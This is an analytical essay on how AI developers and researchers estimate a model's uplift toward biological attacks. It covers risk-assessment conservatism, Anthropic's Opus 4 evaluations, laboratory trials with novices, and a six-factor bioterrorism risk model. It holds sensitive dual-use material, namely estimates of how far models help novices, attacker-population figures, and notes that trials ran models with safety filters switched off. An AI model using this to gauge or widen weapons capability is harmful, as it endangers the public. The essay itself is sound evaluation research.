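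Cautious assumptions can distort comparisons between risks when they overstate some more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe two substances, A and B, where A is truly twice as dangerous. If assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A, and an agency that trusts the figures will control B more tightly. The most uncertain risks tend to be overstated most, because they leave the most room for cautious assumptions. A developer that compares biological with cyber risk has the same problem, since there is far more data on cyber attacks and so less room for such assumptions. Biological risk may still deserve more effort, given the harm a pandemic can do, but comparing two estimates that each combine several cautious assumptions can't establish that.

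They proposed basing decisions on the expected value and letting policymakers say openly how much they would pay to reduce it. They admitted this was a long-range goal. At several steps, such as applying animal results to people, nobody could judge objectively how likely each assumption was to be right, so assessors would have to ask experts. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya point out in *Whereof one cannot speak* that probabilistic methods in general have the same weakness, because the distributions analysts need as inputs often aren't available.

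Some specialists disputed that official estimates were too cautious. Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, by the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency, argues that Congress may have been wrong to call risk experts overcautious. Resources' *How Certain Is That Environmental Risk Estimate?* says true environmental risks could be tens to hundreds of times higher or lower than estimated. If estimates can be that far off in either direction, cautious assumptions at every known step may not make up for what the assessors have overlooked.

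### The reactor rule of 1988

Nuclear engineers found a way to stay cautious without combining so many conservative assumptions. When a reactor loses its coolant, an emergency system has to stop the fuel from overheating. American rules require operators to show by calculation that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F, and in the 1970s the rules prescribed conservative methods for doing so. Later research showed that actual temperatures would be much lower than those methods predicted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in stages, which included an interim policy from 1983, recorded in *Item C-4*, that let companies use statistical analysis to justify relaxing any conservatism the rules did not require.

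The NRC made the full change in 1988 and explained its reasons in the Federal Register (1988), the US government's official journal. An operator could now use a realistic model if it compared the model with experiments, estimated the uncertainty of the result, and showed a high probability of staying under the limit, which remained 2,200°F. The NRC considered the probability high enough if the 95th percentile of the calculated result was under the limit. With a realistic model, caution about uncertainty entered mainly at the end of the calculation, where a reader could see how much there was.

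One objector called the change illegal because it rested only on saving money, and saw nothing wrong with large conservative margins. The NRC replied that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty shrinks, and that resources spent on needless margin could often improve safety elsewhere. It did expect a financial benefit, since some plants would raise their power by about 5%, which it valued at $18 million to $127 million per plant.

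Operators could keep using the old method, and the NRC wrote in a later notice that most cooling evaluations were still done that way. That is reasonable, since a plant that passes under stacked assumptions gains little from an expensive realistic study. Stacking is an inexpensive first check. It becomes a problem only when the result is over the limit, because the analyst then can't tell whether the cause is a real danger or the stacked assumptions.

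One heat-transfer formula turned out to be too optimistic under certain conditions. The NRC let operators keep using it in models it had already approved, because the rest of the calculation was conservative enough to make up for it. But once revisions to a model had lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more, the operator could no longer use the formula under those conditions.

AI risk models can contain the same mixture. Suppose a model overstates the number of attackers by a factor of four and, because it leaves out alternative routes, understates their chance of success by a factor of 3.6. Its result is nearly right. If an analyst then accurately corrects only the number of attackers, the new estimate is 3.6 times too low. The NRC also required operators to report any error that moved the temperature by more than 50°F in either direction, and did not let them offset errors in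 opposite directions.

### What AI risk models lack

Anterola and colleagues propose a biological threshold much like the reactor rule. Experts would estimate a range for the model's uplift at each step, and a computer would repeatedly draw values from those ranges to calculate the combined uplift. The model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the combined uplift exceeded a fixed ratio, such as two. Nobody can use this threshold yet because it depends on estimates for the steps that hold attackers back most, and those estimates don't exist.

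The larger obstacle is the lack of failure data. Reactor engineers tested emergency cooling in small vessels and then at full scale, which showed more margin than the small tests had suggested. Cancer risk assessors had data from laboratory animals and heavily exposed workers. But Anterola and colleagues write that effectively no sophisticated biological attacks have succeeded in modern times. Analysts can't observe the number of attempts, the chance of completing the whole chain or the harm, so they have no outcomes to check a risk model against. They also have less time. The research behind the reactor rule took more than a decade, while a new AI model can replace the one under study within months.

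Without outcomes to check against, an analyst can't know whether a stated 95th percentile is accurate. If the experts in the example with four independent factors were overconfident, three times the median might really be only the 80th percentile of each factor. The stacked figure of 81 would then lie at about the 95th percentile of the product, and the mean would rise from 2.4 to about 30 times the median. The stacked figure would be less than three times the mean, instead of 33 times. Before cutting a stacked estimate by a large factor, an analyst therefore needs evidence that the ranges are wide enough as well as evidence that the inputs lean high.

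## From test scores and written plans to help for a person

Developers have more data on how much an AI model helps than on any other input to a risk model. But most of that data is model scores on written tests, and uplift is about what a person achieves. A common shortcut is to conclude that if a model scores higher than experts, a novice who uses it becomes as capable as an expert. This assumes that the user gets everything the model has to offer and that anyone who can pass the test can do the work.

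Anthropic built the shortcut into some of its tests for Claude Opus 4. In one set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic used the model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice" and set the threshold at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions. The model beat them on 17 of the 33. The method is a sensible way to rule out a capability, because a novice is unlikely to get more out of the model than it contains, but it works less well as an estimate of how much the novice gets.

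### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with several statements, and in the usual format a person or model gets credit only for marking all the true ones and none of the false ones. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) rate the VCT well above two other common biology tests because it targets practical know-how that people can't look up.

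Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading virologists averaged 22% on the test, novices with AI models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Inferring help for a person from a model's test score seems to work well here, since the novices with AI models outscored the experts.

The novices' score comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and Scale AI. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through several sets of biology questions, including 60 from the VCT. They alternated between using AI models and only the internet. They scored 5.1% on the VCT with the internet alone and 27.7% with the models.

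That is a large improvement, but the comparison with experts is weaker than it looks. The novices had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no AI. On 60 questions, the novices' score of 28% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so their lead of 5.5 points could be luck. The experts also had to work alone. According to Hindustan Times, teams of top virologists perform about as well as the latest models, which suggests the experts' score of 22% badly understates what they can do under normal working conditions. A novice who outscores a virologist on this test still can't grow viruses for a living, as the virologist does.

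The all-or-nothing marking also stretches the differences between groups. Suppose that every question has five statements (the real number varies from four to ten) and that a participant has the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. The score is then that chance to the fifth power, and we can work backwards:

| Group | Score on the VCT | Implied share of statements judged correctly |
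|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 55% |
| Experts | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 77% |
| Latest models alone | 58% (midpoint) | 90% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the statements and 3% of the questions right, so the novices without a model did little better than chance. Models multiplied the novices' score by 5.4 but the implied share of correct statements by only 1.4. Strict marking may well be more realistic, because a single false belief can ruin an experiment. But a ratio that depends so heavily on the marking rule is a poor input to a risk model.

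Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks. But this is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a ratio of roughly 3.5 and a gain of about 12 percentage points.

### How help gets lost between the model and the user

The scores of 28% for novices with models and 55% to 61% for models alone come from different generations of models. The novices mostly used models from the first half of 2025, when the highest score on the test was 43.8%, according to Ho and Berg. OpenAI's o3, one of the models the novices could use, achieved that score. If the novices had matched it, they would have gained 38.7 points over using the internet alone. They gained 22.6, so about two fifths of the available help never reached them, rather than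 the half that the first two scores suggest.

To get help with a failed experiment, a person has to notice what matters, describe it to the model, judge the answer and act on it. The study has some evidence on how well people judge answers. Of the participants with models, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so part of the loss probably came from novices who overruled correct answers. Novices with models were also overconfident, scoring only about 45% across the tests when they said they were 100% confident. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from cold war bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

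The VCT can't measure how much information is lost when a person describes a problem, because the question writer has already picked out the relevant details, supplied any image and listed the possible answers. A novice in a laboratory might photograph the wrong thing, or not realise that anything had gone wrong. Even the assisted score of 28% may therefore overstate how much the assistance would help with a real experiment.

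It may also understate the help. A novice who had copied o3's answers could have expected to score about 44%. An attacker who learned to trust the model more would recover much of the loss without learning any biology. So for questions with a written answer, it is plausible to assume that the user gets the model's full score.

An analyst can't apply a standard discount of two fifths, either, because the loss varied widely between tests. On a set of questions about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41%, the same as the average for models alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25%, compared with 49% for models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, they scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online.

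In one long virology task, the models gave no measurable help. Participants with only the internet scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this explains the result, since participants didn't have to find the right source. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks comes from faster searching, and that part would shrink for an attacker who already had the right papers.

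All of these are desk-based tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, concluded that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with laboratory work.

### Scoring rules that raise the result

Some choices raise a score before any user is involved. One is removing the model's safeguards. An analyst estimating the residual risk then has to add their effect back as a separate factor. The size of that effect depends on the safeguards. In the novice study, which used ordinary versions of the models, about 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. But only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its new classifiers, so this result is weak evidence about today's filters.

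Another choice is to report the highest score of several related models. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4, saved at different points in training, and gave its decision-makers the highest scores any of them achieved. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cyber tasks, so the combined results could describe a model more capable than any that existed. Chance also raises the highest score. If five snapshots are equally good and each score has a random error of 5 points, the highest of the five will on average be about 6 points too high.

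A third is to count the best of several attempts, as the first section described. On the second of its long virology tasks, Anthropic did this and also took the highest result across snapshots, so Opus 4's score of 0.72 reflects two choices that raise it.

These rules are useful for ruling out a capability. The same generous rules applied to Sonnet 4 on that task, which makes the finding that it fell short more convincing. But when a model passes under them, its score is closer to an upper bound on what a user would get than to an estimate of it.

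### The best of thirty answers

Anthropic chose differently for SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, which ask how to engineer harmless organisms and serve as a weak proxy for work on novel weapons. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on them, and scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic kept the average as the fairer measure because the answers are hard to verify and an attacker would not know which ones were right.

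How well this reasoning holds depends on how good the attacker is at choosing. A rough formula is

user's score = 0.45 + s × (0.81 − 0.45)

where s is 0 for a user who picks an answer at random and 1 for a user who always picks the best. If the user's judgement closes half the gap, the score is 0.63. A user who falls for confident but wrong answers could even end up below 0.45. Anthropic's choice amounts to assuming that s is zero, which is a reasonable guess for a novice but can fail in several ways.

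- The user can check answers cheaply, for instance with ordinary software or published data.
- The user can afford to act on several answers and see which one works.
- Correct answers recur while the errors differ, so a user who knows nothing can simply take the most common answer. This doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.
- The user is an expert.

The last of these matters most here, because Anthropic used creative biology to assess the higher of its two thresholds, which at the time concerned help for state programmes with moderate resources. Such a programme has specialists and laboratories, so it can sort good answers from bad much more easily than a novice can. But according to Anthropic, people with PhDs later averaged only 0.14 on these questions, so even they might not recognise a good answer. Recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one, but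 nobody knows how much easier it is in this case.

More attempts would not necessarily have helped, either. If each answer had an independent 45% chance of being right, at least one of the 30 would almost certainly be right on every question, and the best-of-30 score would be close to 1. The actual score was 0.81, so there must be questions that Opus 4 does poorly on no matter how many times it tries.

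Anthropic did not apply the same reasoning to the long virology tasks, where it reported results from five attempts. Evaluators could settle the question by measuring s directly. They could have novices and experts pick the best of the model's answers to harmless questions, then compare their picks with the average answer and the actual best.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Trials with people avoid some of these problems because they measure what the user produces. The best known is the two-day bioweapon-planning trial from the first section. Plans written with Opus 4 scored 63% and the control group's plans scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53, which is below the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

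Both scores carried an error of 13 percentage points. The first section varied only the assisted group's score, which was enough to carry the ratio past 2.8. But the control group's uncertainty matters more, because 13 points is 52% of 25 and only 21% of 63. Together these give the ratio a relative error of √(0.52² + 0.21²), or about 56%. What this implies depends on what the 13 points stand for:

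| If ± 13 points is | 95% range for the ratio | Chance that the true ratio is above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% |
| one standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% |
| the standard deviation among nine participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% |

The percentages are rough, because the calculation assumes that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve and that, before the test, no value was more likely than any other. Still, on all three readings there is a substantial chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and Anthropic said the result was too close to rule out ASL-3. For Sonnet 4, which scored 42%, the first reading gives a chance of only about 5%. That may be too low, because Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot that was probably weaker than the released model.

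Grading adds further uncertainty. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary from that model's release, gives the model's uplift as about 2.1. Anthropic later reported 1.53 for the same model under an updated version of Deloitte's rubric. If the new rubric explains the drop, it moved the ratio by about twice the distance between Opus 4 and the threshold.

### Where 2.8 comes from

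Anthropic attributes the threshold to its "threat analysis", which found that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The system card does not show how Anthropic arrived at either number, and Ho and Berg also found this unclear. The numbers may come from a probabilistic model that Anthropic mentions using to translate test results into real-world uplift.

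The upper figure, a ratio of 5, can't apply to plan scores as they stand. The control group scored 25%, so perfect plans would give a ratio of 4. Ho and Berg noted this, and added that the ceiling of 4 assumes a maximum score of 100%, because the system card doesn't state the range of possible scores. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Ho and Berg suggest means the gain divided by the assisted score. If so, that limit is also out of reach, since perfect plans would give 0.75.

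The thresholds probably began as limits on real-world uplift that Anthropic then applied to written plans. Anthropic acknowledges that plans are a much weaker proxy and says it adopted a similar threshold for them to be conservative. This choice is conservative only if plan scores rise by a larger factor than the chance of a successful attack does.

The chance of success may not rise in proportion to test scores. Suppose a plan has five parts, all of which must be right, and a group's score is its chance of getting each part right. If the control group scores 25% and the assisted group scores 63%, the whole plan is right 0.1% of the time in the control group and 9.9% of the time in the assisted group. The assisted group's score is only 2.5 times as high, but it succeeds about 100 times as often. If the plan also needs a sixth part that nobody in either group can get right, no plan works and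 the model's help makes no difference to the number of attacks.

All the participants' plans contained critical failures, which fits the second case but doesn't exclude the first. If 9.9% of assisted plans were flawless, a group of nine would produce none about 39% of the time. An attacker might also discover a failure and fix it. In the trial, people with Opus 4 wrote clearly better plans, and Anthropic later added that these had substantially fewer critical failures. Using 2.53 as a multiplier for the number of successful attacks requires an assumption that the trial didn't test.

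The number of critical failures in a plan may be a better guide than its score, because it relates directly to whether the plan could work. Anthropic used this measure in a later trial of Opus 4.6, in which PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more critical failures would rule out the higher threshold, and the experts' protocols averaged 5.6. If failures occur independently, about 17% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 1.8, and about 0.4% would have none at an average of 5.6.

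Earlier trials looked more reassuring. The think-tank RAND ran one in 2023 and published it in 2024. It found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with AI models and plans written with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a trial with GPT-4 in the same period. Anthropic describes its own results as an update to this earlier research because, it says, models had become much better by mid-2025. The older trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models that are several generations old.

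### Are proxies good enough?

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and were critical of them overall. Sets of fixed questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argue that a low score on such questions is reassuring but a high one is hard to interpret. For most of the other evaluations, companies publish so little about their methods that outsiders have to take the results on trust. None of the evaluations fully tests hands-on skill or laboratory access, which the strongest sceptics regard as the main obstacles.

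They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they still thought Anthropic was largely right to activate ASL-3, because the same evaluations left the danger plausible.

The usual reply is that nothing better is possible. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* calls the gap between proxies and the real task unavoidable, because it would be highly unethical for a company to test whether its model can take someone all the way to a working weapon. Hindustan Times notes that making a weapon's components to demonstrate uplift would probably also violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A Microsoft team that designed modified DNA sequences on a computer in 2025 did not make any of them, because it had heard that doing so might look like weapons development.

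The reply is right about the final task, but it doesn't answer all of the criticism. Ho and Berg accept that companies have to keep some details of a rubric secret. But it would be safe to publish the range of possible scores, and probably also the arithmetic behind a threshold of 2.8. Outsiders could then check whether a ratio of 2.53 is close to anything important.

Evaluators could still find out how well a proxy predicts success despite the ban on dangerous experiments. They could ask people to write a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure and then have the same people carry it out. If those who scored 63% succeeded much more often than those who scored 25%, analysts could use the measured link between plans and results instead of assuming one. The link might not hold for a weapon, which takes longer to make and can go wrong in more ways, but the estimate would at least start from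 evidence.

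## What laboratory trials with novices changed

Anyone who estimates uplift from test scores or written plans assumes that knowledge shown on paper carries over to laboratory work. This assumption became more important in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In a 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the people behind the largest laboratory trial so far recalls that it was unclear whether novices could use such a model to do practical work they couldn't otherwise do.

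Two trials have since tested whether AI models help novices in the laboratory, and the larger one found no significant benefit on its main measure. Its result rules out the largest estimates of uplift for models from mid-2025, but is consistent with anything from no help to a doubling of the success rate.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The main reason to doubt the assumption is tacit knowledge, the unwritten skills of lab work. Olvera gives the example of pipetting, or measuring and moving tiny volumes of liquid. It depends on the position of the tip, the speed of the hand and the thickness of the liquid, and a model can explain all this without giving anyone the muscle memory. Hindustan Times says a textbook alone also can't teach someone to work out why an experiment failed and how to fix the next one.

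Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that treating different laboratory skills as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. In their ranking, manual techniques like pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Following a protocol in the right order and spotting common failures each take weeks to months to learn. Only diagnosing new kinds of failure takes years, and they think the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a genetic engineering competition each year.

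Those students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice mistakes, so the numbers are weak evidence of how a person working alone would do. In a risk model, the dispute is about the chance that someone with good instructions can carry them out. If that chance is high, an AI model that supplies the instructions removes most of the difficulty.

### A pilot with ten people

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. The task, which took about three days, was to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more.

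| Outcome | With ChatGPT o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and a test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Even if o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot can't show what novices would achieve without that help. The pilot was more informative about how models fail. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

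Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift, because most of the internet group completed it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete unaided. The larger trial had the opposite problem, because too few participants in either group succeeded.

### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues report a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. At random, 76 were given access to the internet without AI tools, and the other 77 were given access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

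Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but no protocols and no instruction on the equipment. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial, but the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers also registered their analysis plan before they learned this.

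The tasks used harmless materials to imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with models did so, compared with five without. Most of the percentages below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues give.

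| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, and its difference was significant among the 128 people who attended almost every session (80% against 63%). But with five tasks, at least one would show a result that strong about 12% of the time even if the models didn't help with any of them.

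There are other signs of modest help. The model group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. But anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the steps aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence.

Participants both with and without access to models named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more confident that models would have helped.

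### Were the novices clumsy or badly advised?

The trial supports Jia and colleagues on the most basic skills. More than three quarters of the internet group met a strict standard for pipetting accuracy, and over half learned to keep human cells growing without a teacher. Few succeeded at DNA assembly or virus production, which at first seems to support the opposing view.

SecureBio, where Jia and colleagues work, and RAND then reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined DNA assembly. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they did on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with a suitable method, and 12 of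 those succeeded.

The success rate on the practical part is therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Hong and colleagues had already noted that models often gave wrong sequences and materials for this task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong".

If all 60 people in the model group who requested materials had received good advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the group's success rate would have been about 32% instead of 16%, or about 1.7 times the internet group's 18%. This estimate is generous, because the people who identified the right pieces were probably more careful in the laboratory too. Still, it suggests that the models caused a good part of the failure at this task, which better models can remove.

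### What the result rules out

"No significant difference" does not mean that the uplift is zero. A risk model needs the range of effects that fit the data, and with nine successes in total the range is wide. The usual formula for an interval works badly when success rates are close to zero, so Hong and colleagues used a method that starts with a separate 95% interval for each group. These run from 2.0% to 12.6% with models and from 2.8% to 14.5% without. The limits for the difference, in percentage points, are then

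lower limit = −1.4 − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) = −9.9

upper limit = −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = 6.9

This excludes a gain of 22 points, which the researchers had planned for when they expected success rates of 19% and 40%. It doesn't exclude a gain of six points, which would nearly double the unaided rate. The trial was too small to detect effects like that reliably. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

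In an analysis added after the main one, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that novices with AI models are 1.42 times as likely as those without to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the true ratio is above 1. This is presumably the 1.42 that Anthropic's August risk report cites. The interval for completing all three core tasks also ends at 2.62, but it comes directly from the nine successes and starts much lower, at 0.24.

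The statistical model that produced the 1.42 ratio for a single task estimates that AI models make a novice 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would give a ratio of 2.9, but that assumes AI models help equally with every task and that success at one task is independent of success at another. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group. When the same few people succeed at everything, the ratio for completing all the tasks stays close to the ratio for the hardest one.

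### How far different analysts should move

How much the result should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. The two groups were almost the same size, so if models multiply the chance of success by R, each success has a chance of roughly R/(1 + R) of falling in the model group. The chance that exactly four of the nine fall there is

126 × (R/(1 + R))⁴ × (1/(1 + R))⁵

That is about 25% if models make no difference (R = 1), 10% if they double the chance of success, and 0.8% if they multiply it by five. The observed result is therefore 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling, and about 31 times as likely as under a fivefold effect. Now take three analysts who consider only these three possibilities:

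| Analyst | Belief before (no effect / double / fivefold) | Belief after | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 80% / 15% / 5% | 93% / 7% / 0.2% | from 1.4 to 1.1 |
| Undecided | a third each | 69% / 29% / 2% | from 2.7 to 1.4 |
| Convinced | 1% / 9% / 90% | 13% / 49% / 38% | from 4.7 to 3.0 |

The sceptic's estimate hardly changes, since the trial found what they expected. The convinced analyst should give up most of their confidence in a fivefold effect, but can still reasonably believe that models help a lot. One null result with nine successes is not enough evidence to make the two agree. All three rows concern models from mid-2025, so applying them to a newer model means assuming that it helps about as much.

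Forecasters had also overestimated how many participants would succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave 8% and 16%.

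Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 of them didn't change their answer and nine raised it. A small change makes sense because the question included laboratory accidents, and because an attack also depends on motives and materials that the trial didn't test. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate rose to 0.7%, only about double the original 0.3% despite the fivefold uplift in the laboratory.

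### Which way the trial could be wrong

The most common objection is that the models were old. Participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August 2025, towards the end of the trial, and the other models they used were older. This implies that the trial understates what current models can do, and some direct evidence supports that. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written questions. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. However, answering questions from an old transcript is a written test, and only a laboratory trial can measure how much better answers help a novice at the bench.

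Limited user training is another reason to think the trial understates how much models could help a determined attacker. The participants had four hours of instruction, while an attacker could practise for months, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. People who used the models more were not significantly better at cell culture, which might suggest that more practice would not help. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle much (an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73), and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

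The eight-week limit could have distorted the result in either direction. With more time, the model group might have turned its lead on the intermediate steps into finished tasks, in which case the trial understated uplift. But extra time helps the internet group too. Half of the model group had succeeded at cell culture after about 31 days, and half of the internet group after about 45 days. A patient attacker could wait the extra two weeks, so on tasks that most people eventually manage, a deadline makes the models look more useful than they would be to someone without one.

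Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than in real work. Olvera adds that the virus was simpler than influenza and that the trial left out the release of a weapon. The trial therefore probably overstates how often novices would succeed, and with it the gain in percentage points. It doesn't necessarily overstate the ratio. The ratio would change only if models help with the missing steps, for instance by finding supplies, and it would then go up.

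Two design choices tend to overstate the help a new model adds in practice. The models had no filters, but an attacker using the same companies' products would have to get past filters. The comparison group had no AI tools, but a real attacker without the newest model could still use an older or freely available one.

With so few successes, the trial may have missed a real benefit from the models, but the models may also have made no difference or even hindered the novices. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, and calls the trial a snapshot.

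### The missing trial with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used models from 2026. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result gave a median prediction that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. The 7% figure now looks low, because Rodriguez and colleagues have since shown how often bad advice caused the failures.

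A repeat would need more people or easier tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would need about 250 participants in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. Recruiting that many is possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of a pre-release model that had 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. But giving 500 novices eight weeks in a laboratory would cost far more than a written exercise. A cheaper option is to choose tasks that perhaps a quarter of unaided novices can complete, since about 120 people per group would then be enough to detect a rise from 25% to 40%.

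Until someone runs such a trial, an analyst assessing a 2026 model can start from the range of 0.74 to 2.62 for a single task, but has good reason to extend it upwards. How far to extend it is a matter of judgement. The lower end deserves less weight than before because the models no longer make some of the mistakes that wasted participants' time.

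## Attackers, other available tools and the steps AI does not help with

The laboratory trials measured how much AI models help a novice who already has a working laboratory and a reason to come in every day. The risk of an attack also depends on how many people attempt one, what obstacles they face outside the laboratory, and what tools they would have used without the model. No trial measures these factors, so analysts estimate them from crime records, past pandemics and expert opinion.

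### A risk model with six parameters

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combines such estimates into a risk model for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. It covers one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist group, make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The calculation is a product of six factors:

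expected deaths per year = people with the means × share who could make the virus × share who would get past the practical obstacles × share who would try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. His central values are below, with 90% ranges in brackets. "Science graduates" have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

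| Factor | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 (40,000 to 400,000) | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | 200 million (100 to 400 million) |
| Could make the virus | 20% (5% to 50%) | 1% (0.1% to 4%) | 0.1% (0.005% to 0.2%) |
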